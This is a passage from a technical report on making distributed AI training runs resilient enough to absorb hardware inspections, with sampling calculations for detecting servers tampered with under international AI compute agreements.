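*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that wait. A central program, running on ordinary processors, collects the updates that have arrived and gives an absent learner a weight of zero, so the other learners never stop. A learner that has been away for long copies up-to-date state from another before it resumes training.

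*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) models failures by assuming that each chip is interrupted once a year. For an eight-chip server, that is 22 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, almost ten times the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. With 1.2 million chips, a run with eight learners achieved 88% goodput, while one that dropped slices but stayed synchronous achieved 58%. The paper compares the 88% with 27%, but the lower figure is for a system with no elasticity. With 150,000 chips, the eight-learner run achieved 98% and the synchronous run 88%. Even the 150,000-chip case assumes about 411 interruptions a day, compared with 28 on the larger reference run at Meta's rate, so most of the benefit of using eight learners would come at larger sizes or higher failure rates.

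Model quality changed little when chips failed. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with failures simulated for 1.2 million chips averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 69.7 for the synchronous version, and 58.6 compared with 59.4 on images. The team made similar comparisons, without failures, for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Douillard reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, but all of these models are small. Quality also depended on whether the central program waited for slower learners. When learners ran at different speeds and the program proceeded as soon as one had reported, the text average fell from 54.4 to 51.4. A short wait for the others raised it to 55.3.

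Using several learners makes an inspection less disruptive because a restart halts only one of them. With eight learners, halting one for 10 minutes loses 75 seconds' worth of the run's output. If the whole learner had to wait 2 days for its missing server, the run would lose 6 hours' worth.

| Design | Idle while one server is away | Cost of 2 days without a spare | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
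| Ordinary synchronous training | The whole run | 48 hours | In routine use |
| Dropping a replica | One of 12 replicas | 4 hours | About 98,000 GPUs, once |
| Dropping a slice | About 3% of capacity | 1.4 hours | Google's full Gemini 2.5 run |
| Rerouting within pipelines | Only the missing server, if the gaps suffice | About 84 seconds on the smaller run | 96 accelerators, or 1,536 GPUs in simulation |
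| Decoupled learners | At most one of eight learners | Up to 6 hours | On the order of 1,000 chips, with simulated failures |

### Reinforcement learning

After the main phase of training, developers usually improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In many systems, some servers, called samplers, only generate attempts, while others, called trainers, update the model. Samplers need a recent copy of the model but take no part in the gradient exchange, so the developer can remove them without stopping the trainers.

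*RLBoost* (2025) uses this difference to save money. It runs samplers on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time, but keeps the set of trainers fixed because they are tightly coupled. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a similar practice in production at ByteDance, where software starts extra samplers on spare GPUs when work piles up.

*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces a failed sampler while everything else continues. If any trainer fails, all the trainers restart, but the samplers keep generating and one of them can take the failed machine's place. In tests on 256 GPUs with an 8-billion-parameter model and a trainer fault injected in about one step in ten, effective training time was above 80%, compared with 60% when every fault restarted the whole task.

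An operator could use samplers as spares for inspections too. If inspectors wanted to examine a trainer, a sampler could take over its role, though the trainers would have to restart once. Assuming the run has 1,000 samplers, losing one would slow sampling by about 0.1%.

Only a limited number of samplers can leave at once. The trainers need a complete batch and stand idle until the last attempts finish, according to *PEARL* (2026). In the tests in *Belayer* (2026), a system that restarted failed samplers from scratch slowed suddenly when more than two failed in the same step. Attempts can take a long time when the model uses software tools, and losing a half-finished one wastes that work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has dealt with a related problem by storing unfinished attempts outside the GPU job, which lets an interrupted job reconnect and continue, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute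 (DSec)* (2026).

*ROSE* (2026) reports that repeatedly losing and adding samplers can take over 20% of total training time, but this applies to rented machines that come and go constantly and each take tens of seconds to set up. Even at a full minute of setup each, 60 inspections in 90 days would add only about an hour, mostly on the replacement servers.

### Repeating a run exactly, and finding the memory

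Elastic training also makes a run harder to reproduce, because the servers present at a step determine how the system divides the data, which random numbers each accelerator uses, and the order in which the system adds the gradients. This makes it harder for engineers to find chips that give wrong answers by repeating steps exactly, and for inspectors to check a training record by repeating part of it.

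Google repeats a suspicious step immediately, within the elastic run. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google replayed about 0.25% of steps for this reason, and that 6% of the replays revealed real hardware corruption. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* instead describes logging the order of events so that engineers can replay an irregular run later. In ElasWave, Kang and colleagues keep each piece of data's original random numbers when it moves to another server, which reduced the deviation from an undisturbed run by about 78%. Adding numbers in a different order can still cause small differences, though they found no effect on how well training converged. Any such replay would require the operator to record which servers contributed to each step.

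The remaining objection is that preparing for missing servers can take too much memory. Some systems keep backup copies on the GPUs. When Gandhi and colleagues tested one such system, Bamboo, it ran out of memory on a model of only 3.35 billion parameters. ElasWave keeps its backup copies in the servers' ordinary memory instead, which slowed training by less than 1%.

In Meta's design, each replica has to hold the complete model and the values used to update it, so memory limits how small a replica can be. Salpekar and colleagues settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved some of this data to the servers' ordinary memory, from which a GPU can fetch a gigabyte in about 60 milliseconds. If the larger reference run were divided into 20 replicas instead of 12, the training time lost to a 2-day absence would fall from 4 hours to 2.4, but each GPU would have to hold about two-thirds more of the model.

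## Returning inspected servers to the run

After an inspection, a server stays out of service until the operator has checked that it still works. A server that comes back faulty can set the run back more than the pause to remove it did. No operator appears to have published a procedure for returning inspected servers, but several describe what they do after repairs, when technicians have handled a server in much the same way.

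### Testing a server before it rejoins

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 501-billion-parameter model on clusters with thousands of GPUs. Any server returning from repair has to pass a 2 to 2.5-hour acceptance test that puts its GPUs, processor and connections under heavy load. A similar test at Amazon takes 1 to 2 hours, according to *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026).

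This testing matters most for a check in place. If the 4 hours assumed for that check includes a 2-hour test, inspectors get only 2 hours with the server. If they need all 4, the server is absent for 6 hours or more. The same test lengthens a 2-day removal by only about 5%. An operator might accept a shorter test for a server that nobody had opened. The system in *SIGMA* has both a quick and a comprehensive test.

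Technicians would first refit any parts the inspectors took out, put the server back in its rack, and reconnect its power, network and any liquid cooling. They would then switch it on and check for leaks and abnormal temperatures. The temperature check has to continue under load, because GPUs slow down when hot to prevent damage. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, a GPU at 60°C ran at 1.93 GHz and one at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz, 28% slower.

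The next step is to check the server's firmware. Inspectors want proof that the server runs an approved version, and the operator wants the version and settings to match those on the other servers. Reflection AI lists firmware mismatches among the causes of failures in its runs. The operator should check the settings again after the last test, because testing can change them. Wan and colleagues traced one slowdown to an NVIDIA diagnostic tool that had removed a lock on the GPUs' clock frequency.

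*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), an account of a deep-learning cluster, gives a useful list of stress tests. The cluster's operators check every byte of GPU memory, multiply matrices with the memory full, load the processor, and measure the speed of storage and of the links between GPUs. Testing each part separately can still miss a fault. In *SuperBench*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud that slowed down only when computing and communicating at the same time.

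Network tests need at least one other server. Liu and colleagues tried groups of two, four and eight, and found that two were enough to expose most communication faults.

The last test is a trial computation with a known answer. At ByteDance, each machine loads the same weights into a small reference model, trains it for one step on fixed data, and compares its result bit by bit with the other machines' results. Salpekar and colleagues repeatedly run a longer version on a single server and compare the checkpoints. They first have to turn off some optimisations that can give slightly different results even on healthy hardware.

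A server that fails any of these tests may be out of service for much longer. On Azure, 38.1% of incidents took more than a day to resolve and 10.3% took more than two weeks. Xiong and colleagues' tests identified 10.36% of servers as defective over two years. If two of every twenty inspected servers failed and each took two weeks to repair, the average number of servers absent would rise from 1.3 to 2.3. Some of those faults would have existed before the inspection, and running the same test beforehand would identify them, but it would keep each server out of service for another 2 hours.

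### Crashes and slow servers

A crash is the easiest problem to recognise, and the smaller reference run loses 11 to 24 minutes to one if the error message is clear. On the newly deployed accelerators in *SIGMA*, many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often while still loading data or a checkpoint. Some faults make a job hang instead of crashing. When network cards failed at Reflection AI, a software bug kept the error from reaching the training program, and the job stalled until a timeout ended it.

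A slow server is harder to notice because training continues. If the network adapter serving one GPU fails, NVIDIA's communication library sends the traffic through another GPU's adapter without raising a hardware alarm. Repairing such degraded connections at Amazon cut the time per step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds. Every server waits for the slowest, so such a fault wastes 3.4% of the whole run's time, or 50 minutes a day, which is about as long as ten planned stops on the smaller run.

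Amazon's engineers restart a job immediately if a server slows it by 20% or more. If the slowdown is around 10% and sustained, they wait until the next checkpoint to restart it. A 3.4% slowdown could therefore last for days. To find the server responsible, Salpekar and colleagues measure how long each GPU spends exchanging data. Healthy GPUs join the exchange early and wait for the slow one, so the GPU with the shortest time is usually the one delaying the rest.

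Standard tests often miss these servers because they are short and mainly check that the hardware works, not how fast it runs under a long load. With only standard tests, Amazon's jobs ran for an average of 6.6 hours between failures. Adding a longer performance test raised this to 8.1 hours, monitoring during training raised it to 9.2, and an improved version of the test raised it to 16.7. Amazon's engineers added these measures one after another, so some of the gain may have come from the gradual removal of bad servers.

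Liu and colleagues report that their detection method missed 7.8% of slow servers and wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy ones. If those rates applied to inspected servers, about one in eight healthy servers would go through unnecessary repairs before returning to the run.

### Wrong numbers without an error

Silent data corruption may be the most expensive problem, because the server keeps its normal speed and reports no fault. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, which took hours or days to investigate. All 37 came from seven of the roughly 4,000 servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. At ByteDance, engineers once needed more than 8 hours of offline stress testing to identify the faulty machines.

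*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent data corruption. It compared the results of training the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one. In one set of experiments, three of the 15 made no errors. Others made errors only in occasional bursts. On the worst server, the error in a single step reached 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

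A short trial computation can easily miss an intermittent fault. If a server makes errors in a share *p* of steps, independently of one another, a test of *n* steps detects it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a server makes an error in one step out of 1,000, a single-step test has a 0.1% chance of detecting the fault, and a 3,000-step test has a 95% chance. Real errors come in bursts and may depend on temperature or load, so even the longer test is less certain than the 95% figure implies. The test should run in the server's own rack at its normal working temperature, not on the inspectors' workbench. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the servers with silent corruption.

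Training can survive some of these errors. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the model's prediction error stayed close to normal during pretraining, although its weights drifted from the correct values. During later fine-tuning, some faulty servers caused sudden jumps in prediction error, and in a few cases these ruined the model. Each of these models trained on a single server. In the smaller reference run, averaging over 128 replicas would divide one replica's error by 128, but every replica would then apply the reduced error.

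In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in 7,664 training runs, based on the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100. Training tolerated infrequent errors, but when defects affected critical circuits or certain number formats, even moderate error rates could make training diverge, so that the model stopped learning. The size of the first disturbance is a poor guide to the eventual damage. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some large errors fade as training continues, while others distort later updates and do lasting harm.

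Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, limited the damage by repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious. They tested this on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating the step suits a passing error, but a server with a permanent defect could make the same error again.

### Servers that fail repeatedly

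A small number of servers cause a large share of failures. Kokolis and colleagues identified 24 such servers in the larger of Meta's two research clusters, or 1.2% of the total. Removing such servers cut the failure rate of jobs on at least 512 GPUs from 14% to 4%. The cluster's failure rate varied widely from month to month, so other improvements may have contributed.

Faulty GPUs accounted for 28.2% of the root causes in both clusters, ordinary memory modules for 20.5%, and PCIe devices for 15.4%. The servers with these faults had passed routine health checks, and engineers found them only by looking at weeks of records. Among 100 servers that inspectors picked at random, about one would probably already be failing repeatedly.

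Repairs do not always solve the problem. On Azure, the average time between incidents on a server fell from 719 hours after its first incident to 152 hours by its twentieth. Xiong and colleagues suggest that technicians often repair just enough to restore service and leave other worn or broken parts in place. However, each average includes only servers that went on to have another incident, so unreliable servers dominate the later figures.

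Operators therefore tolerate only a limited number of problems from each server. Amazon's engineers replace a server that needs attention three times in a week, and Reflection AI allows two failures of the same health check before it treats a server as a repeat offender. Kokolis and colleagues include how often a server has left service among their warning signs. Inspections would add to that count, so an operator should record them separately. Otherwise, it might discard healthy servers.

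### Faults caused by handling

There is little evidence on damage from handling. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), an account of training open language models, mentions badly seated cables as one of the problems found while testing two new clusters. Kokolis and colleagues list poor electrical contacts as a likely cause of PCIe errors, but do not say how many errors resulted from them. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) found that maintenance was the most common documented cause of network incidents in Facebook's data centres, at 17%, against 13% for hardware failures. Those figures are for network equipment, not GPU servers.

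No public figures seem to exist for leaks from disturbed coolant couplings, or for how often accelerator servers fail soon after technicians remove and refit them. It is still possible to calculate how common such failures would have to be before they mattered. Suppose a stop costs C minutes and releases *b* servers, and each extra failure costs F minutes. The number of extra failures per 100 returned servers that would double the cost of the stop is

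*x* = 100 × C / (*b* × F)

C is 5.1 minutes on the smaller run and 10 minutes on the larger. The crash rows below use ByteDance's times for detecting and tracing a fault. The row for numerical faults uses 71 minutes, the average time ByteDance took to resolve them on its 9,600-GPU jobs. The last row assumes the run has to discard 8 hours of work.

| Extra failure | Smaller run, one server per stop | Smaller run, twenty per stop | Larger run, one per stop | Larger run, twenty per stop |
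|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, traced quickly (11 or 15 minutes) | 46 | 2.3 | 68 | 3.4 |
| Crash, traced slowly (24 or 28 minutes) | 21 | 1.1 | 36 | 1.8 |
| Slow server, unnoticed for a day (50 minutes) | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Numerical fault (71 minutes) | 7 | 0.4 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Numerical fault, 8 hours discarded (assumed) | 1.1 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

If inspectors remove servers one at a time, handling would have to cause a crash in at least a fifth of them to double the cost, which seems unlikely. If they remove twenty per stop, one to three crashes per 100 servers would double it, and nobody can rule that out from public data. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, 100 returned servers would cause about seven interruptions in their first 30 days even if handling caused no crashes. An operator would therefore need records from roughly 1,000 returned servers to distinguish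 two extra crashes per 100 from chance.

The thresholds for batches are low mainly because a stop takes so little of each server's time. Doubling the length of a 5-minute stop would add only 0.004% to a 90-day run. Discarding 8 hours of work would add 0.4%, so the trial computation deserves more of the testing time than readers might expect from its place at the end of the list.

### Easing servers back in

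The operator can keep testing a returned server while it waits in the spare pool, instead of leaving it idle. Ma and colleagues confirmed that some of their faulty servers had worked correctly at first and began to fail only after use in training. Running smaller jobs or repeated trial computations would put the server under load while a failure would do little harm.

During reinforcement learning, returned servers could start as samplers, which can usually fail without stopping the trainers. In Reflection AI's reinforcement-learning run, samplers made up about 80% of the job's resources, and only about 16% of failures affected the trainers and forced the whole job to restart. When a sampler crashes, the system restarts its unfinished attempts. Servers returned as samplers still need the trial computation, because a sampler that computes wrongly could feed bad attempts into training.

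Returning servers to the run a few at a time also makes faults easier to trace. If numerical errors begin soon after one inspected server joins, engineers can check that server first, but if twenty joined together, any of them could be the cause. When no server stands out, ByteDance's engineers divide the servers into groups and repeat part of the training on each group. They then repeat the test with new groups, in which no two servers from the same original group are together. The faulty server is the one that was in a failing group both times. This works only if the fault appears during both tests, and Wan and colleagues warn that it takes considerable time. Only 1.23% of failures in ByteDance's large jobs required it.

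## Working out how many servers inspectors need to see

Inspectors can catch an owner who has tampered with many servers by examining a random sample, which will probably include at least one altered server. Finding one is enough to prove tampering and justify a wider search. The sample must be larger if the owner altered only a few servers or if some alterations are hard to detect.

### The chance of finding an altered server

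Suppose a run has N servers, the owner has tampered with M of them, and inspectors pick *n* at random. The first server they pick is clean with probability (N − M)/N. If it is, N − 1 servers remain, of which N − M − 1 are clean, and so on. The chance that the whole sample is clean is

P(miss) = (N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − *n* + 1)/(N − *n* + 1)

and the chance of finding at least one tampered server is 1 − P(miss). If the owner has tampered with 20 servers in the smaller reference run, or about 1%, a sample of 10 has a 9% chance of including one. A sample of 100 has a 63% chance, and a sample of 284 has a 95% chance.

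When the sample is a small part of the run, the calculation simplifies to

P(miss) ≈ (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so *n* ≈ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of servers tampered with and *p* is the chance of detection that inspectors want. For 95%, this is close to 3/*q*, or 300 servers at 1% and 30 at 10%. The exact numbers are slightly lower because inspectors never pick the same server twice.

| Share tampered with | Smaller run: tampered servers | Smaller run: servers to examine | Larger run: tampered servers | Larger run: servers to examine |
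|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 205 | 29 | 1,229 | 29 |
| 5% | 102 | 58 | 614 | 59 |
| 1% | 20 | 284 | 123 | 295 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 529 | 61 | 588 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1,590 | 12 | 2,714 |
| One server | 1 | 1,946 | 1 | 11,674 |

If 1% of servers have been tampered with, inspectors need to examine almost the same number in both runs, even though the larger run has six times as many servers. That sample is 14% of the smaller run and 2.4% of the larger one. The required confidence affects the sample size less than the share of tampered servers does. In the smaller run with 20 tampered servers, inspectors need to examine 222 servers for 90% confidence and 420 for 99%.

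Nobody knows how many servers a cheating owner would need to alter, because that depends on what the owner wants to hide. If the owner had to falsify the logs of one whole replica, for example, they would need to alter 16 servers in the smaller run, and inspectors would have to examine 349 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server. In the larger run, a replica has 1,024 servers, so inspectors would have to examine only 35 for the same chance.

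An owner who alters individual accelerators can make them harder to detect by putting them in the same few servers. If 1% of the smaller run's accelerators are altered and each is in a different server, 164 servers contain one, and a thorough search of a sample of 36 servers would probably find at least one. If the owner packs the altered accelerators into 20 servers, inspectors have to search 284 servers for the same chance of finding one.

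Inspectors who don't know whether the altered accelerators are packed together or spread out could remove 284 servers and examine one randomly chosen accelerator in each. Their chance of finding an altered one would be about 95% if they are packed together and 94% if they are spread out. Shavit's estimate of an inspector's work implies two hours per chip, so this would take 568 hours of labour, compared with 4,544 to examine all eight accelerators in each of those servers.

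### Inspections that miss tampering

These numbers assume that inspectors always recognise a tampered server. If they recognise one with probability *d*, the chance of missing every tampered server is roughly (1 − *d* × *q*)ⁿ, and the sample must be about 1/*d* times as large. When 1% of the servers in the smaller run have been tampered with, the sample grows from 284 servers to 355 if inspectors recognise 80% of the tampered servers they inspect, and to 569 if they recognise half. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody appears to have published a test of how well inspectors can find tampering in AI accelerators.

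Inspections can also raise false alarms. If 1% of clean servers looked suspicious (also an assumed figure), a sample of 284 would produce about three false alarms. Inspectors would need to examine those servers again, more carefully, before accusing anyone.

A larger sample compensates for misses only if each inspection has some chance of detecting tampering. It doesn't help against tampering that leaves no trace. In an example from Shavit, an owner could run a chip on old firmware without the required logging, then install the approved version shortly before an inspection. Shavit's remedy is to make chips prove remotely, at an earlier date, that they have the approved version.

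*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons to doubt that chips can protect their own records. It cites a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. A software attack might leave nothing that an inspector could find with a microscope.

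A manufacturer could also build a hidden weakness into every chip. Inspectors would not need a random sample, because one successful deep examination of any chip would reveal the weakness. Superficial examinations would miss it even if they covered thousands of chips, so inspectors would have to scan a chip's physical layout and compare it with the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

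### Shavit's scheme for finding forbidden runs

The best-known calculation of this type answers a different question. Shavit wants to find out whether an owner has secretly carried out a forbidden training run on any of its chips. Each chip would save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory at random times and log a short code, called a hash, that identifies the snapshot. Inspectors who find a hash can require the owner to produce the matching snapshot and the records of the training run behind it. The number of chips they must sample in each monitoring period is

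*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (H/(*a*TC)) × (1 − e^(−*f*Tₘ)))] × Tₘ/T

where

- H is the number of arithmetic operations above which a run breaks the rules
- *a* is the number of operations one chip can do in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the owner has
- *f* is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days

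The run needs H/(*a*T) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(*a*TC). The term with *f*, which has the same role as *d* above, is the chance that the chip saved at least one snapshot. That chance is 95% for a 30-day period at the assumed rate of one snapshot every ten days. The factor Tₘ/T spreads the sample over all the monitoring periods in the run.

Shavit assumes that inspectors know about every chip the owner has and want a 90% chance of detection. The scheme also assumes that chips run at their full rated speed, which is cautious because the owner would need more chips if they ran slower. The table gives Shavit's results for Nvidia H100s.

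| Operations (H) | H100s needed to finish in a year | Samples a year from 1,000 chips | From 100,000 chips | From 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

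For the third row and an owner of 100,000 chips, the run takes up 314 chips for a year, or 0.314% of the stock. Multiplying by 95% gives a 0.298% chance that a sampled chip has an incriminating snapshot, and

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298) = 771 samples a year

However, the caption of Shavit's table sets T at 30 days, and with that value the formula gives 758. A 30-day run would need 3,819 chips instead of 314, but inspectors would have only one monthly sample to catch it. For the fourth row, the same change lowers the number from 60 to 45. The published figures match a run lasting a year, so the 30 days in the caption is probably the monitoring period.

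The two results for the third row are close because an owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each sample is less likely to include one of the run's chips, but inspectors take more samples before the run ends. Shavit finds that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5% in relative terms. If a run uses a fifth of the owner's chips, for example, stretching it out indefinitely reduces the chance from 90% to about 87%. Shavit also proves that using more chips for less time cannot lower the chance of detection.

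Several owners could evade the scheme by each contributing a few chips to a shared run. To prevent this, Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock, which requires far more samples. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 samples a year. Shavit estimates this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

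### Applying the scheme to a declared run

The smaller reference run matches the fourth row. At full speed, 16,384 H100s would do 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But Shavit's formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, because a snapshot from the first H operations could have come from a permitted run. To guarantee catching a forbidden run of that size, inspectors would have to set H at half the run's total operations and take about 120 samples a year instead of 60.

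That is still far fewer than 284 servers in 90 days. In Shavit's scheme, every chip used in the forbidden run is likely to hold evidence, so a large run leaves evidence on a large share of the chip stock. In a declared run, most servers may be doing what the owner claims, and inspectors are looking for the few that are not.

Shavit's samples also come from all the owner's chips, including those that are idle or serving customers. If the smaller reference run used 16,384 of an owner's 100,000 chips, a programme of 60 samples a year would take only two or three accelerators from the run in 90 days, and a programme of 771 would take about 31. If those 31 came from different servers, they would be enough to detect tampering with 10% of the run's servers, but would have only a 26% chance of detecting tampering with 1%.

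### What other proposals ask of inspectors

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* addresses a case closer to that of a declared run. It describes "tampering detection inspections" at data centres and storage facilities, some of them soon after manufacture. Its formula is the simplified one above multiplied by F, the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the sample. For the smaller run at 1% tampering, the formula gives 299 servers each time. The paper does not specify how many times a year inspectors would do this.

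The paper's worked example covers a hypothetical world with 2.5 billion AI chips, in which a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. To have a 90% chance of detecting it, inspectors would need to make 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year, equivalent to one full sample a year. To estimate the cost, the paper assumes each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day, or 2,400 chip-hours.

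That assumption is reasonable for the smaller reference run but too low for the larger one. Halting 16,384 accelerators for 5 minutes and removing eight of them for 2 days loses about 1,750 accelerator-hours. On the larger run, with a 10-minute halt, the total is about 16,800, seven times the assumed loss. Removing several servers per halt would reduce the difference.

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors routinely visit registered data centres to confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. If visits would be too infrequent to catch an owner moving chips and using them elsewhere, they recommend cameras and controls at the perimeter. Baker and colleagues call for routine inspection of a random sample of tamper-evident enclosures.

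In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list data-centre inspections among ten methods and warn that none is foolproof. They think inspections could probably detect forbidden training only if chips kept logs of their activity. They recommend combining methods so that one covers another's weaknesses. This would also reduce how much inspectors had to learn from opening servers.

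*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most demanding proposal, a draft treaty. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips, and anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would also forbid inspectors to take storage devices out of the facility, so the operator would have to remove a server's drives before the server could go to an outside laboratory.

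The draft would ban both reference runs because it prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations. The smaller run would pass that limit in 17 hours at full speed. A permitted run lasting 90 days could use only about 129 H100s at full speed, or roughly 16 servers. Inspectors could examine every server, so they would hardly need to sample.

### Swapping servers before an inspection

Random sampling works only if the owner cannot replace tampered servers with clean ones before the inspection. Traditional nuclear safeguards required 24 hours' notice of an inspection, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and newer agreements reduced this to 2 hours or less. Even 2 hours would give an AI developer with warm spares enough time to swap servers. In the smaller run, the developer could replace 20 servers during a single 5-minute stop, which would not look unusual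 because the run already stops every few hours.

If an owner replaced 10 of the smaller run's 20 tampered servers in time, inspectors would need to examine 529 servers instead of 284. If the owner replaced all 20, no sample would be large enough.

The operator does need some warning, to save a checkpoint and prepare spares. Inspectors could announce how many servers they will take without saying which ones. They would start watching the exits before giving notice, and draw the serial numbers only when the spares were ready. The nuclear paper suggests similar controls against hidden chips, in which inspectors check whatever leaves a room or the building during a visit. Cameras would have to cover the period before the inspectors arrived.

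Spares are most useful near the servers they replace, so inspectors could also announce how many servers they will take from each part of the data centre. Taking 25 servers from each of the larger run's 12 replicas still gives at least a 95% chance of detecting tampering with 1% of the servers, whether the owner has concentrated it in one replica or spread it evenly.

Inspectors must draw from a list that includes servers that are not training at the time. If repairs took several days, the smaller run would have 18 to 30 servers out for repair on average, so an owner could hide all 20 tampered servers by reporting them as broken. An owner could also hide them among spares or servers in transit. The nuclear paper proposes that data centres keep chips for a minimum period after delivery, so that an operator cannot always claim to have just shipped the chip an inspector wants to see.

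Inspectors should keep servers that have already passed an inspection in the pool they choose from. Suppose 20 servers have been tampered with, and inspectors examine 95 servers a month for three months. If they never choose the same server twice, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, but the owner can safely tamper with any server they have already seen. If they draw from the whole run every month, the chance falls only to 94%, and the owner risks being caught whichever server they alter.

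An owner might also put a tampered server's label on a clean one. The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly had serial-number stickers. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, where inspectors can read it physically or through software. Inspectors would have to compare that number with their own record rather than rely on the sticker.

### Checking servers without removing them

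Seals, cameras and serial-number records could let inspectors remove servers less often. A seal shows whether anyone has opened the server since the last inspection, and a camera shows who approached it. If inspectors can see the seal from outside, the server may not have to pause. The IAEA already uses seals on a large scale in nuclear verification, checking about 25,000 a year. Scher and Thiergart note that seals and cameras help to detect tampering but cannot prevent it.

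Inspectors could remove fewer servers by checking the seals on most of them in place, but they would then be relying on the seals. Assuming a seal check detects 80% of tampering, 355 checks would give a 95% chance of finding a tampered server if the owner had altered 1% of the servers in the smaller run. Inspectors could then remove 29 other servers to find out whether someone had learned to defeat the seals. They would probably find the problem if it affected 10% of servers, but would have only a 25% chance if it affected 1%.

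Baker and colleagues describe a way to verify a run without removing any accelerators from it, and without trusting their silicon or inspecting it in depth. Some devices outside the accelerators would record a random sample of the data passing between servers, and others would measure power use. Computers that both sides trust would then repeat random segments of the training and check that the results, network traffic and power use matched what the developer had declared.

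Both sides would agree on a simple, public design for the monitoring devices and take apart a random sample of them. Deep inspection, which is very difficult for an advanced AI chip, would apply only to this much simpler hardware. This approach would also avoid replacing AI chips whose built-in security turned out to be flawed, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

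Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Monitoring from outside also leaves more room for deception than reading a chip's own records. A developer might find false training data that reproduces the declared results, or hide a second computation within the normal variation in power use. Baker and colleagues describe possible countermeasures but think owners could probably get around the system until researchers make substantial progress.

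The monitoring devices would need inspection as well. If each server had one device, inspectors would need the same sample of 284 in the smaller run to find tampering with 1% of the devices. Technicians could probably replace a power meter while its server kept working, if the meter were designed for that. Replacing a device on a network link might have to wait until the run next stopped.

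## Choosing an inspection schedule that a run can absorb

To have a 95% chance of detecting tampering that affects 1% of the servers, inspectors need to examine 284 servers in the smaller reference run and 295 in the larger, or 22 to 23 a week over 90 days. The resulting delay comes from pauses of the whole run, the lost work of the servers that are removed, and faults in some servers when they return.

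### Adding up the delay

The calculation needs these quantities:

- K, the number of servers inspected during the run
- *b*, the number taken at each stop
- N, the number of servers in the run
- T, the planned length of the run
- *u*, the length of one stop
- W, the time each server is out of service
- *h*, the share of returned servers that cause an extra fault
- F, the time the run loses to each such fault

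The run stops K/*b* times, and each absent server takes away 1/N of the run's capacity for a time W. Adding the losses gives

delay ≈ (K × *u*/*b* + K × W/N + K × *h* × F) / T

Simple addition is accurate enough if each part is no more than a few percent. The formula assumes that a spare replaces every removed server and that spares do other useful work between inspections. If the operator keeps *b* spares idle for the entire run, the missing capacity is *b*/N instead. For weekly batches of 22 on the smaller run, that is 1.1%, compared with 0.3% if the spares have other work.

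The next table applies the formula to weekly batches. It assumes each server is away for 2 days and each stop lasts 5 minutes on the smaller run and 10 on the larger. It also assumes handling causes one extra crash per 100 returned servers, which engineers are slow to trace.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Servers inspected | 284 | 295 |
| Stopped time | 13 × 5 = 65 minutes | 13 × 10 = 130 minutes |
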